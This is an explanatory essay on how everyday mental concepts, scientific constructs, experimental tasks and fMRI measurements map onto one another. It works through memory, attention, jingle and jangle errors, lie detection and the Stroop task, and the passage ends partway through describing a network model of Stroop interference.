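# How everyday mental concepts, experimental tasks and brain activity map onto one another, and why one task rarely identifies one concept

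## Everyday words, scientific constructs, tasks and brain measurements

Cognitive neuroscience studies how the brain produces mental abilities such as remembering, paying attention and deciding. Researchers typically record people's brain activity during a task and describe the result in mental terms, for example by saying that a region takes part in memory or self-control. Such a description combines an everyday word, a scientific construct, an experimental task and a brain measurement. Since the early 2000s, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have disagreed about how well these four correspond.

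In a typical experiment, Caplan and Madan measured brain activity to study why people remember pairs of words better when the words name things that are easy to picture (BIKE and ROCKET) than when they do not (COPE and TRUST). Participants learned pairs of both kinds and then took a cued-recall test, in which they saw one word and had to produce its partner. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, was more active while they studied the picturable pairs. Other regions gave no additional support that could explain the better recall. *Language and/or memory* (Piai, Madan and Francken, 2025) reports that Caplan and Madan concluded that the advantage comes from memory mechanisms and not from language.

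The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on three assumptions that the scan cannot test. The first is that "memory" names a single ability, and that recalling a newly learned word pair is a fair sample of it. The second is that the task draws on this ability, and that comparing picturable with unpicturable words does not chiefly pick out a difference in how people understand words. The third is that activity in the hippocampus is a sign of memory. Piai and colleagues themselves give a reason to be cautious about this third assumption. They describe a study by Hilverman and Duff of three people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, who had had severe amnesia for more than 17 years but showed no typical language deficits in standard tests. When asked to name pictures, the three gave fewer correct answers than ten healthy people. Three patients are very few, and their injuries,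 from oxygen loss or encephalitis, may have extended beyond the hippocampus. But if the hippocampus does help people find words, we cannot tell from its activity alone whether the explanation is memory or language.

### The four layers

An everyday concept is a mental category that people use in ordinary speech. Francken (2025), in *How to build a cognitive ontology*, gives the example of memory, a word people use without needing a definition when they talk about childhood memories or playing a memory game. The meaning of such a word depends on the setting. Francken and Slors (2018), in *Neuroscience and everyday life*, point out that neuroscientists who hope to detect lies with brain scans use a concept of lying that differs considerably from the one that matters in court. A laboratory participant often gives a false answer because the experimenter asked for one, while a lying witness means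 to deceive people who expect the truth.

A construct is a mental ability or process that a science posits and defines. Working memory, for example, is the ability to keep a little information available for some seconds while using it, as when someone holds a telephone number in mind long enough to dial it. Psychologists posit working memory, which they do not observe, to explain what people can and cannot do. Constructs are often narrower than everyday words, so memory and attention are each divided into several constructs. Constructs can also be much wider. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, cite a definition of memory as a change in a system's internal structure that comes from experience and alters how the system responds later. Under that definition, biologists can ask whether transferring RNA from one sea slug to another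 transfers a memory, which has little to do with the everyday sense of memory as recalling one's childhood.

A task is a fixed experimental procedure with stimuli, instructions and a scored response. In the n-back task, participants see a series of items, such as digits, and press a button whenever the current item matches the one *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version with the digits 4, 9, 4, 1, 7, participants should press once, at the second 4. The experimenter counts missed matches and wrong presses, and can make the task harder by raising *n*.

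An operationalization is the choice of a task and a score to stand for a construct, here the n-back task and its error rate for working memory. Any such choice relies on what Francken and colleagues call a model of the task performance, which is a set of assumptions about how the stimuli engage the ability and how the ability drives the response. In a model of the 2-back, for example, a person might read the new digit, compare it with the older of the two digits held in mind, decide whether to press, and then drop the older digit and store the new one. Working memory does the holding and replacing, but errors can also arise in reading, comparing, deciding or pressing.

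To justify the choice fully, researchers would need evidence, independent of people's performance on the task, that the task involves working memory. Francken and colleagues hold that researchers rarely if ever have such evidence, because the ability can be observed only through tasks. The strictest operationalists of the early twentieth century avoided this problem by defining each ability as whatever its task measures. On that view, no two tasks can measure the same ability, and researchers cannot infer anything about life outside the laboratory from a score. Most researchers therefore distinguish the ability from the task in principle.

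In practice, researchers often blur the distinction between a task and the mental process it is meant to measure. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. The phrase implies a theoretical claim, that the procedure isolates one particular process, even though it reads like a plain description. Ninety-nine abstracts contained "N-back working memory task", although other researchers had by then seriously questioned whether the n-back measures working memory at all. These counts show that the claim usually enters a paper as part of a task's name, where few readers will look for it, but they don't show how many researchers had considered the claim and accepted it.

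### Functional MRI and the contrast

The fourth layer is the brain measurement, which in this literature most often comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI, or fMRI), a method that tracks blood oxygenation. When nerve cells in a patch of tissue become more active, the extra blood flow brings in more oxygen than the extra activity uses. The scanner can detect this change because blood with and without oxygen has different magnetic properties. It divides the brain into voxels, blocks typically two or three millimetres on a side that each contain hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, and records one value per voxel every second or two. The blood response peaks about five seconds after the cells become active. Functional MRI therefore shows roughly where activity rose over some seconds, but it doesn't show which cells were active, and it blurs together the steps of a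 decision that takes less than a second.

The signal also adds up over time. Poldrack and Yarkoni think researchers underrate one consequence of this, which is that a region's measured activity is likely to rise when it works for longer, for whatever reason. Suppose a region works equally hard on every trial, but for 0.8 seconds on easy trials and 1.2 seconds on difficult ones. If the signal sums linearly, difficult trials will produce about one and a half times as much of it. A researcher could conclude that the region makes a special contribution to difficult thinking when it has only spent more time doing the same thing.

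The raw number from a voxel means little, so researchers work with differences. A contrast is the difference in behaviour or brain activity between two conditions of an experiment. For the n-back task, a common comparison is the 0-back condition, in which participants press whenever one fixed digit appears. They see the same kind of display and press the same button, but need not keep track of the series. For each voxel *v* the contrast is

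contrast(*v*) = average signal(*v*) in 2-back − average signal(*v*) in 0-back.

Suppose this difference is reliably above zero in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the outer surface of the front of the brain. A report might then state that working memory activates the prefrontal cortex, but the researchers measured only a difference between two conditions. A region that is highly but equally active in both does not appear in the result. If the researchers had subtracted a period of rest instead, the difference would have included activity from seeing digits and pressing buttons. The brain map therefore depends as much on the choice of comparison as on the scanner, and the difference can be attributed to a single process only if everything else is equal between the conditions.

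Poldrack and Yarkoni imagine a task that engages only working memory and reliably activates the lateral prefrontal cortex. This would show that working memory is sufficient to activate the region, but other processes might activate it as well. Reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from observed brain activity, therefore needs further evidence.

### One-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many

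The table below uses ticks to show how two neighbouring layers relate, with two constructs and three tasks as an example. In the digit span task, participants repeat a list of digits. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, they sort cards by a rule, such as colour or shape, which they must work out from feedback and which changes without warning. Task-switching is the ability to move from one rule or task to another.

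| Kind of mapping | Construct | n-back | Digit span | Wisconsin card sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Working memory | ✓ | | |
| | Task-switching | | | ✓ |
| One-to-many | Working memory | ✓ | ✓ | |
| | Task-switching | | | ✓ |
| Many-to-many | Working memory | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| | Task-switching | | | ✓ |

In a one-to-one mapping, each construct has one task and each task measures one construct. In a one-to-many mapping, a construct may have several tasks, but each task still measures only one construct, so a low score on any task points to one ability. In a many-to-many mapping, some constructs have several tasks and some tasks measure several constructs. Linking just one task to a second construct is enough to turn a one-to-many mapping into a many-to-many one. Francken notes that researchers use card sorting to measure working memory as well as task-switching. A low score may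 therefore come from trouble keeping the rule in mind or trouble giving it up, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

Francken and Slors raised the general difficulty in their 2014 paper *From Commonsense to Science, and Back*. If mental abilities and brain activity map onto each other many-to-many, it is hard to infer which ability a given set of brain data explains. In 2025, Francken restated the claim to cover many-to-many mappings between everyday concepts, scientific concepts, tasks and neural data.

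Her argument begins with the everyday word "memory", which has many uses. Scientists add their own when they speak of working memory or long-term memory. There is no standard working-memory task; researchers use the n-back, the digit span and the delayed match-to-sample task, in which participants judge after a pause whether a new item matches an earlier one. Different tasks meant to measure the same ability produce different patterns of brain activity. Francken and colleagues cite work by McDermott and others in which memorizing word lists and recalling a childhood experience, both routinely used to study remembering, activated partly different regions. Finally, many regions and networks serve more than one function. Piai and colleagues describe an automated analysis of many published imaging studies that compared the brain map for language with the one for memory. It found a correlation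 of 0.37, a substantial overlap that still leaves most of the variation in each map unshared.

These examples show that every link branches, but they are not a survey, so we can't tell from them how much it branches or whether some words, tasks or regions come close to one-to-one. A tick also doesn't show differences of degree, since a region may respond strongly to one process and weakly to ten others.

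Even modest branching at each step creates many routes from an everyday concept to brain regions. Let *A* be a table linking everyday concepts to constructs, *B* a table linking constructs to tasks, and *C* a table linking tasks to brain regions, with 1 for a link and 0 for no link. The matrix product *ABC* gives the number of routes between each concept and each region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word covers two constructs, each construct has three tasks of its own, and each task activates four regions. The word then has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 routes to brain regions. If the six tasks activate only eight different regions between them, each region lies on three routes on average, and activity there is not enough by itself to identify the construct or task involved.

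The same problem arises in any attempt to interpret signals inside a system. Labeling a signal "memory" requires choosing a word, a construct and a task, and a mistake in any of these choices can make the label wrong even when the measurement is accurate.

### Cognitive ontology

The constructs in such a table come from a cognitive ontology, a list of the mental abilities or processes that someone takes to exist, with the relations between them. In data science, an ontology is instead a standard vocabulary that keeps laboratories from giving the same thing different names. Some philosophers also use the term for very general proposals about what sorts of thing a mind contains, for instance that it contains processes rather than states. Here, the term means the list, though a shared list also needs shared names.

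Poldrack and Yarkoni give the example of a protein that some papers call DARPP-32 and others "protein phosphatase 1 regulatory subunit 1B". Molecular biologists can use an entry number in a public database to confirm that both names refer to the same molecule. Psychologists have no comparable way to settle whether two papers on attention concern the same process. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* draws a similar contrast between "synapse" or "neuron", which scientists can define objectively, and "attention" or "altruism", which they often define vaguely or not at all. The paper adds that such words may also depend on culture and the fashions of the time, so it is uncertain whether researchers can ever agree on one ontology.

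Part of the difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the list. Francken describes a scale that runs from "memory" to "working memory", then to a part of working memory, such as maintaining information without reworking it, and finally to a single procedure such as the n-back. If the entries are too coarse, researchers pool results from different abilities. Entries that are too fine lead back to strict operationalism, in which each task has its own ability and there is nothing to generalize. Francken expects cognitive neuroscientists to need finer entries than they now have, and she allows that the right fineness may depend on the purpose. For example, a clinician who wants to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease may need to divide memory differently from a researcher who studies the neural mechanisms of memory.

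## How memory and attention split into several scientific constructs

Psychologists divide memory by how long it lasts, by what it is about and by whether the person is aware of remembering. They distinguish working memory, which lasts some seconds, from long-term memory, which can last a lifetime. The kinds of memory divided by content include episodic memory for particular events in one's own life, such as yesterday's dinner, semantic memory for general knowledge, such as what a fork is for, and procedural memory for skills, such as riding a bicycle. Memory is explicit when a person knowingly recalls or recognizes something, and implicit when past experience changes what a person does without any attempt to remember.

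Some of the best-known evidence for these divisions comes from Henry Molaison, known in research as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could still repeat a short list of digits, but he forgot new events within minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. This is hard at first because the mirror reverses some of the movements. H.M. made fewer errors over three days of practice and kept his improvement from one day to the next, although he could not remember having done the task before.

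H.M.'s memory for digits supports the division by duration, and his tracing supports a division between skills and events. But tracing might be easier to learn than events are to remember, in which case one weakened memory system could support the first but not the second. If so, no patient should show the opposite pattern. In 1984 Maryanne Martone and colleagues reported something close to it in patients with Huntington's disease, which damages structures deep in the brain. These patients were slow to learn to read mirror-reversed words but recognized the words almost normally. A single memory system cannot easily explain both their results and H.M.'s.

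### Divisions that cut across one another

Textbooks often arrange these categories in a tree. Memory branches into working and long-term memory, and long-term memory branches into explicit and implicit memory. Episodic and semantic memory then go under explicit memory, and procedural memory goes under implicit memory. In a tree, two categories either have no members in common or one lies wholly inside the other. For any categories *X* and *Y*, one of these must hold:

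*X* ∩ *Y* = ∅, or *X* ⊆ *Y*, or *Y* ⊆ *X*.

Semantic and implicit memory partly overlap, because some cases belong to both and each also has cases of its own. Semantic priming belongs to both. In semantic priming, people recognize "nurse" as a word faster when they have just read "doctor". The effect depends on knowing what the words mean, but the readers are not trying to remember anything.

| Example | Semantic | Implicit |
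|---|---|---|
| Saying what a nurse does | ✓ | |
| Recognizing "nurse" faster after "doctor" | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tracing a star in a mirror better after practice | | ✓ |

Reserving "semantic memory" for knowledge that people consciously recall would preserve the tree of memory types. But the same knowledge of what a nurse is would then count as semantic memory when someone explains the word and as something else when it speeds up their reading.

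Dividing memory by duration also produces different groups from dividing it by content. A phone number that someone is dialling for the first time is held in working memory, while their own number is in long-term memory. A division by content would group both numbers together and separate them from a face seen a second ago. Researchers sometimes mix these divisions in one list. The automated analysis of language and memory that Piai and colleagues describe divided memory into episodic, semantic and verbal working memory. Episodic and semantic memory differ in content, but working memory differs from both in duration.

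When researchers label a brain signal "semantic memory", they specify what the memory is about but not whether the person was aware of using it. Two laboratories can therefore both use the label correctly and still be studying different things.

### Kinds of attention

In 1890 the psychologist William James wrote that "everyone knows what attention is". Later experimenters turned the word into several constructs.

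Selective attention is the ability to process one thing and ignore others. In 1953 Colin Cherry played a different stream of speech into each ear and asked people to repeat one of them aloud. They could do this but could report little about the other stream beyond basic qualities such as its pitch. Sustained attention is the ability to keep watching for something over a long period. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s by having people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Divided attention is the ability to do several tasks at once.

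Psychologists also distinguish goal-driven attention, which a person directs on purpose, from stimulus-driven attention, which is drawn by something in the surroundings. Michael Posner developed a procedure that can produce either kind. Participants look at the centre of a screen and respond when a target appears on the left or right. Just before the target, they see a cue, which is either a central arrow pointing to one side or a flash at one of the two places. They respond faster when the cue is correct and more slowly when it is misleading. The arrow helps because participants intend to use it, while the flash attracts their attention whether or not they want it to.

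Like the categories of memory, the categories of attention overlap. Selective attention can be goal-driven, as when people use the arrow to select a place, or stimulus-driven, as when the flash draws them to one. Some cases fit neither description. People who have earned money for finding red shapes tend to notice red shapes later, even when red is no longer their goal and the shapes do not stand out. In 2012 Edward Awh and colleagues argued from such cases that dividing attention into goal-driven and stimulus-driven leaves out the effects of past experience.

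Attention also overlaps with memory. In a retro-cueing experiment, participants see several coloured circles, which then disappear. An arrow points to where one of them was, and participants later judge whether a particular circle has changed colour. They perform better when the arrow pointed to the tested circle, even though the circles were gone when it appeared. Researchers describe this as attention to the contents of working memory, so the same result is evidence about both constructs.

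### Whether "attention" names one thing

*No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) argues that scientists should stop using "attention" as the name of a single mental or neural system. The authors list eleven abilities that textbooks and websites attribute to attention, from searching for an object to combining the features of an event. They think it very unlikely that one set of mechanisms produces all eleven, and cite evidence that most can be separated in behaviour and in the brain.

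Hommel and colleagues also object that researchers use "attention" both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. Suppose people respond faster to a target on the side where an arrow pointed. A psychologist might call this an effect of attention, then explain it by saying that attention moved to that side. The explanation adds nothing unless the psychologist can describe what moved, and how, without referring to the faster response. Hommel and colleagues find a similar confusion in theories of limited capacity, where some theorists use "attention" for the limit on how much people can process and others use it for how people cope with that limit.

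Hommel and colleagues' last objection is that researchers cannot separate attention from neighbouring constructs such as intention. Their main example is the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain. Cells there respond according to where an animal is attending, and people with damage to the region often fail to notice things on one side. But the cells' response to the same sight also changes with the movement the animal is preparing. Neuroscientists have argued for about five decades over whether the region directs attention or reflects what the animal intends to do. Hommel and colleagues think "attention" and "intention" are the wrong categories for describing what the region does. They point out that people see better at the place they are about to reach for, even when their eyes stay still. Preparing to grasp something helps people spot an object of unusual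 size, while preparing to point helps them spot one in an unusual place.

These experiments show that preparing a movement changes what people perceive, but attention and intention could still be separate processes that constantly influence each other. The argument that "attention" covers a variety of abilities is stronger, at least against anyone who expects one mechanism behind the word.

The philosopher Wayne Wu accepts the experiments but rejects the conclusion. In *We know what attention is!* (2024), he argues that the standard tasks are built on a shared conception of attention, namely that a person who mentally selects something in order to respond to it is attending to it. Cherry's listeners select words in order to repeat them, and participants in a retro-cueing experiment select a remembered circle in order to judge its colour. Researchers who accept these tasks as tests of attention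 therefore agree on a condition for it. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu claims only that such selection is sufficient for attention, so he can allow that a sudden noise may catch someone's attention without leading to any further response.

Critics have questioned whether selection is sufficient for attention. Someone walking across a room uses information about the position of their legs to guide each step, but they do not normally attend to their legs. To answer this objection, Wu would have to show that this information guides the walking without the person having selected it. According to *Attention as a Unitary Concept*, selection alone is also not general enough to match what people ordinarily mean by "attention", and about half of the word's current meanings can be related to selection.

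The two sides disagree less about the brain than their titles suggest. A speaker at the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* symposium defended a shared conception of this kind, under which ordinary cueing and retro-cueing test the same kind of attention. But the speaker granted that attention is not a neural mechanism and does not explain behaviour as a mechanism would. On this view, attention is something people do, and different mechanisms may make it possible in different tasks. A researcher can therefore use Wu's definition to identify when a participant is attending, but not to determine what a signal in the parietal cortex contributes.

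Hommel and colleagues extend their doubts to memory. Psychologists have responded to new findings by proposing more and more memory systems, and they often explain a kind of remembering by pointing to a system of the same name. Hommel and colleagues suggest that some kinds of memory may instead be by-products of systems that serve other functions.

### Jingle and jangle errors

Such vocabulary encourages two mistakes, which psychologists call jingle and jangle errors. A jingle error, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. For example, a researcher would make this error by using Mackworth's results on watching a clock to predict how easily a flash distracts people, because both concern attention. A jangle error, which Truman Kelley described in 1927, is assuming that two things differ because their names differ. If Hommel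 and colleagues are right about the parietal cortex, the long dispute over attention and intention was partly a jangle error.

Jingle errors lead researchers to combine findings that do not belong together, while jangle errors lead them to keep related findings apart. Correcting one error can produce the other. A psychologist who splits "memory" into twenty constructs will make fewer jingle errors but may give two names to one process, which is a jangle error. To avoid both, researchers need a way to tell when two constructs are the same, and they do not agree on one.

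Piai and colleagues, for example, ask whether language and memory are separate domains, narrowing the question to retrieving a word and recalling something from a recent episode. Evidence from patients is mixed. Kensinger, Ullman and Corkin found that H.M.'s brain damage had not affected his vocabulary or grammar, which suggests that the two abilities are independent. But a meta-analysis by Eikelboom and others found poor episodic memory in people with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that first and mainly damages language. These patients did worse than healthy people even when the test used pictures instead of words, so their difficulty with language does not obviously explain the result.

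Piai and colleagues also compare electrical brain activity in two tasks. In one, people decide whether they have seen an item before. In the other, they hear the start of a sentence, such as "The farmer milked a", and then name a picture of a cow. Unlike a less helpful sentence, this one lets them retrieve the word before the picture appears. In both tasks, retrieval comes with stronger slow rhythms (about 2 to 8 cycles per second) in the inner part of the temporal lobe. Faster rhythms (about 8 to 25 cycles per second) become weaker in outer temporal and frontal areas.

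Piai and colleagues first give the strongest interpretation of the similar rhythms in language and memory, that people use the same neural machinery to retrieve words and episodes. Later in the paper they withdraw most of that claim. Similar rhythms are compatible with language being the same as memory, being part of it, depending on it or merely influencing it. Each of these claims would need different evidence, and researchers often switch between them without noticing. When Piai and colleagues polled a workshop audience, most of those who answered did not think that shared brain areas, or impairments that occur together, were a good criterion for treating language and memory as one domain. The poll was informal and had at most 89 participants, but both criteria are common in published arguments.

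### Lying in the scanner and in court

Jingle errors can also arise between science and everyday life, as when people assume that "lying" means the same thing in a scanner study as in court. In a common type of lie-detection study, experimenters give participants a playing card, tell them to deny having it when it appears on a screen, and compare brain activity during false and true answers. A scanner could distinguish these answers perfectly in the laboratory but still fail with a witness who meant to deceive, for instance if it was detecting the effort of following an unusual instruction.

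Langleben (2008), who did some of the early research on fMRI lie detection, adds that the studies distinguish lies from truth or some other comparison state but do not positively identify deception. *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016), from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, describes a Maryland murder trial in which scanner evidence might have helped the defendant. The judge refused to admit it because scientists did not generally accept the method, so he did not have to decide whether the laboratory and the court meant the same thing by lying.

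In *Neuroscience and everyday life*, Francken and Slors use the term "translation problem" for the difficulty of applying neuroscientific findings to everyday questions. They propose that neuroscientists could introduce new concepts into ordinary speech, refine existing ones, or change people's views about when a concept such as responsibility applies.

The blogger Neuroskeptic agrees in *Can Neuroscience Inform Everyday Life?* (2017) that laboratory versions of everyday concepts can be crude. Experimenters may study emotion by showing people pictures of chocolate and of bloody injuries. But Neuroskeptic doubts that better concepts would, or need to, make neuroscience useful in daily life. Biologists have learned a great deal about the retina, and this has not changed how people use their eyes. The comparison is reasonable for someone who hopes brain research will help them make better decisions,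 but it does not help a judge who has to decide what a scan shows about a witness.

### Buzsáki's criticism and a reply

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks the problem begins with everyday words. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020), which he wrote in 2001 and later published with a new introduction, he argues that neuroscientists took terms such as "attention", "emotion" and "will" from philosophy and folk psychology, the ordinary way of explaining people's behaviour by their thoughts and feelings. They then assume that each term stands for something real with clear boundaries, and look for where it is located in the brain.

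Buzsáki imagines a study of greediness that finds activity in three brain areas. Even if the researchers ruled out side effects such as a faster heartbeat, others could claim that the task measured selfishness or stinginess. No experiment would settle the dispute, because nobody agreed beforehand on what "greediness" meant. He adds that psychology has far more terms than the brain has distinct areas, so the terms cannot each have their own area.

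Buzsáki's own field provides a real example. The hippocampus produces a regular electrical rhythm called theta. Endre Grastyán, who studied cats in the laboratory where Buzsáki trained, linked theta to turning towards something new. Others linked it to attention, perception or working memory. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, concluded that it accompanied voluntary movement. Researchers thus described the same kind of signal in very different psychological terms. The difference in species may explain some of the disagreement, but Buzsáki concludes that neuroscientists should start from brain mechanisms and use them to develop new terms for behaviour.

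Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that Buzsáki underestimates psychology. Scientists who study language, for example, now divide it into units such as syllables and phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. Comparisons between languages, studies of children and cases of brain injury all provide evidence for these units, and researchers have found brain activity that corresponds to some of them. Buzsáki's objection applies to words like "greed", but much less to constructs that scientists have divided and tested in this way.

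Poeppel and Adolfi also doubt that anyone can start from the brain alone. In the barn owl, certain cells receive signals from the two ears through fibres of systematically varying length. The fibres delay the signals by different amounts, which allows the cells to compare when a sound reached each ear. A scientist who didn't already know that the owl finds its prey by sound would have little reason to measure these delays or think them important. Similarly, biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but still cannot fully explain how it produces the worm's behaviour.

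Poeppel and Adolfi want researchers to take evidence from behaviour and from the brain equally seriously. They suspect that neuroscience depends on the study of behaviour more than the reverse, but they do not claim that psychology must always come first. The theta dispute fits their view as well as it fits Buzsáki's. Describing the rhythm more exactly would not have settled what it was for, and researchers would still have had to compare what the animals were doing when it appeared.

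Both sides in this exchange hope to match psychological constructs to brain mechanisms. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, argues that a psychological category can be sound without matching any one structure or process in the brain. He judges a category by whether it takes part in regular cause-and-effect relationships. If greedy people reliably behave in similar ways for similar reasons, greed could be a useful category even if no brain area or mechanism corresponds to it.

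## What the Stroop task measures

In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a printed word while trying to ignore its meaning. Researchers use this task, like card sorting, to measure more than one construct.

John Ridley Stroop published the task in 1935. He first had people read colour words printed in conflicting ink, such as RED in blue, and found that the ink did not slow their reading. When they named the ink colour instead, they took longer than when naming the colours of small squares. Daily practice shortened the delay but did not remove it, as Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2021) recount in *The loci of Stroop effects*.

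Stroop timed people on whole lists. Most researchers now show one word at a time and record how long a person takes to say the colour aloud or press the key for it. In a matching trial, the word RED appears in red. In a conflicting trial, it appears in another colour, such as blue. A neutral trial shows a word unrelated to colour, such as TABLE, or a string such as XXXX. Researchers calculate two scores from the average response times:

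interference = time(conflicting) − time(neutral)

facilitation = time(neutral) − time(matching)

In most studies, facilitation is only about 25 milliseconds and interference is larger. Many researchers leave out the neutral trials and subtract response times on matching trials from those on conflicting trials. This difference, the congruency effect, is the sum of interference and facilitation, so researchers cannot tell from it how much each contributes.

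*Do Task Sets Compete in the Stroop Task and Other Selective Attention Paradigms?* (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Goldfarb and Henik in which participants took 942 milliseconds on average in matching trials and 1,070 in conflicting ones, a congruency effect of 128 milliseconds. When a cue told them that a colour word was coming, the averages fell to 834 and 1,002, but the congruency effect grew to 168 milliseconds because the cue helped more on matching trials. Anyone who treats a larger effect as a sign of poorer attention would have to conclude that the cue made people's attention worse. The experiment was unusual in that three-quarters of the trials showed letter strings instead of colour words, so other studies may produce different times.

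### One conflicting trial, step by step

Suppose the word RED appears in blue ink, so the correct answer is "blue". The person first sees the letter shapes and the ink colour. These are different kinds of visual information and mostly do not compete, although some experiments have found competition at this step.

When skilled readers see a word, they begin to turn its letters into sounds without intending to. The letters may also activate the full set of mental steps for reading, which competes with the set for naming colours. Psychologists call this competition task conflict. It does not depend on which word appears, so it should also occur with the word TABLE, or with the word RED shown in red.

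Next, the person retrieves meanings. The ink brings the idea of blue to mind and the word brings the idea of red, and competition between these ideas is called semantic conflict. The person must then choose between saying "blue" and "red", or between two keys, and this choice can produce response conflict.

People usually settle the competition between word and colour before they start to respond. In a study by Hodgson and others, participants answered by looking at one of four coloured patches. Conflicting words delayed their eye movements but did not change the movements' size or speed. Kello and others found the same for speech, except when people had only 575 milliseconds to answer. They then also took longer to pronounce the colour name in conflicting trials than in matching ones.

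A person can process the word at one of these steps without any conflict there. For instance, the sound of "red" might only help activate its meaning, and the competition might begin later. Researchers therefore look for pairs of trials that differ only in the conflict they want to isolate.

### Attempts to separate the conflicts

To isolate task conflict, researchers compare matching words with strings such as XXXX. The word RED printed in red gives no misleading information, so if people respond to it more slowly than to XXXX, the tendency to read may have delayed them. People usually respond faster to the matching word, but Goldfarb and Henik found the opposite in uncued trials. They argued that participants suppressed reading less because they saw mostly letter strings.

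Hershman and Henik found further evidence by measuring people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. Pupil size began to differ between words and letter strings up to half a second before it differed between conflicting and matching words. In a study of schoolchildren by Ferrand and others, first graders named colours more slowly when they saw a word than when they saw a repeated letter, whether or not the word matched the colour. Older children were also affected by what the word meant.

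Separating semantic from response conflict has been harder, and researchers have tried three kinds of trial. In one, they assign two colours, say blue and yellow, to the same key, so the word BLUE in yellow has two different meanings but requires only one response. People respond more slowly to these trials than to matching trials, but matching trials are a poor baseline for detecting semantic conflict because facilitation speeds up responses to them. When Hasshim and Parris used neutral words as the baseline instead, the difference disappeared. An unpublished French study by Lakhzoum did find a difference, perhaps because of the language.

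Another kind of trial uses a colour word that is not a possible answer, such as ORANGE when the answers are red, blue and green. Researchers have also used words associated with a colour, such as SKY printed in green. Neither word is a valid answer, but ORANGE may make people think of red, and SKY of blue, which are valid answers. The delay could therefore still come from response conflict. Risko and others estimated that response conflict caused about half of the effect of associated words. The remaining effect was 6 milliseconds with key presses and 10 with speech.

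From evidence of this kind, Parris and colleagues concluded in 2021 that task conflict was a separate source of interference, and that no method had clearly separated semantic from response conflict. In 2023, nearly the same group accepted newer experiments as good evidence for semantic conflict and argued that task conflict might not be needed to explain the interference. They tentatively suggested that people automatically prepare to pronounce any readable word, which delays their retrieval of the colour's name. XXXX has no pronunciation, so it would not cause this delay. They did not rule out task conflict altogether.

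Stroop interference also depends on how people respond. Augustinova, Parris and Ferrand (2019), in *The Loci of Stroop Interference and Facilitation Effects With Manual and Vocal Responses*, found substantially more interference when people spoke than when they pressed keys, and traced the increase mainly to task and response conflict. According to *Evidence accumulation in the integrated and primed Stroop tasks*, letter strings that are easier to pronounce slow spoken answers more, but do not have this effect on key presses. Researchers who replace speech with key presses, as many do to keep people's heads still in a scanner, may therefore be measuring a different mixture of processes.

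### Five interpretations of the score

Researchers have used the Stroop task to measure at least five constructs. Each has its own explanation of why people are slow on conflicting trials and leads to a different prediction.

| Construct | Why people are slow | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | They cannot attend to the colour without also taking in the word | Interference shrinks when the word is harder to notice or lies apart from the colour |
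| Inhibition | They must suppress the word or the urge to say it | People are slower to name a colour if they have just ignored its name |
| Cognitive control | They must keep the goal of naming colours strong enough to outweigh reading | Interference shrinks when people can prepare for conflict |
| Automaticity of reading | They read the word whether or not they want to | Interference persists however people direct their attention |
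| Conflict monitoring | They detect competition between answers and then strengthen control | Interference is smaller just after a conflicting trial |

The strictest version of automaticity is the easiest to reject. Besner and others coloured only one letter of each word and found that interference shrank or vanished. Their participants pressed keys, which makes the effect smaller to begin with, but *How are automatic processes elicited by intended actions?* cites other experiments in which interference fell when the word was separate from the coloured object or when a second word appeared nearby. Reading may start without intention, but how much it interferes depends on where people direct their attention.

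Evidence that the Stroop task measures inhibition depends on how people answer. Parris, Augustinova and Ferrand (2020), in their introduction to the collection *The Locus of the Stroop Effect*, describe experiments by Mills, Kinoshita and Norris in which people were slower to name a colour aloud if they had just ignored the word for it. The delay did not appear when people pressed keys instead. Mills and colleagues concluded that people suppress the spoken name, which would make a key-press version a poor test of this kind of inhibition.

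Interference shrinks after a conflicting trial, as conflict monitoring predicts, but this result has several possible explanations. *Attentional Reorientation and Inhibition Adjustment in a Verbal Stroop Task* (Ménétré and Laganaro, 2019) suggests that it combines a shift of attention between word and colour with changes in inhibition. Aschenbrenner and Balota compared this reduction with another effect that researchers attribute to control, in which words that usually appear in conflicting colours cause less interference than words that usually appear in matching colours. If one control process produced both effects, the size of one should depend on the other. In three experiments it did not, so the two effects probably have different causes.

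### A network without an inhibition process

In 1990 Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland published a network model that produces interference without a component for suppressing the word. The network has one pathway for ink colours and another for words, and both lead to the same set of possible answers. People have practised reading much more than naming colours, so the connections in the word pathway are stronger. A separate unit representing the instruction to name colours boosts the colour pathway. The network gives an answer when the evidence for that answer exceeds the evidence for its rival by a set amount.

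A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let the activation of a unit in either pathway be

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−input)), where input = stimulus strength + boost − 4.

The boost is 4 for the pathway the instructions favour and 0 for the other. Stimulus strength is 1.5 for a colour, 2.5 for a word and 0 when nothing appears. The evidence from a pathway is the rise in its activation when the stimulus appears.

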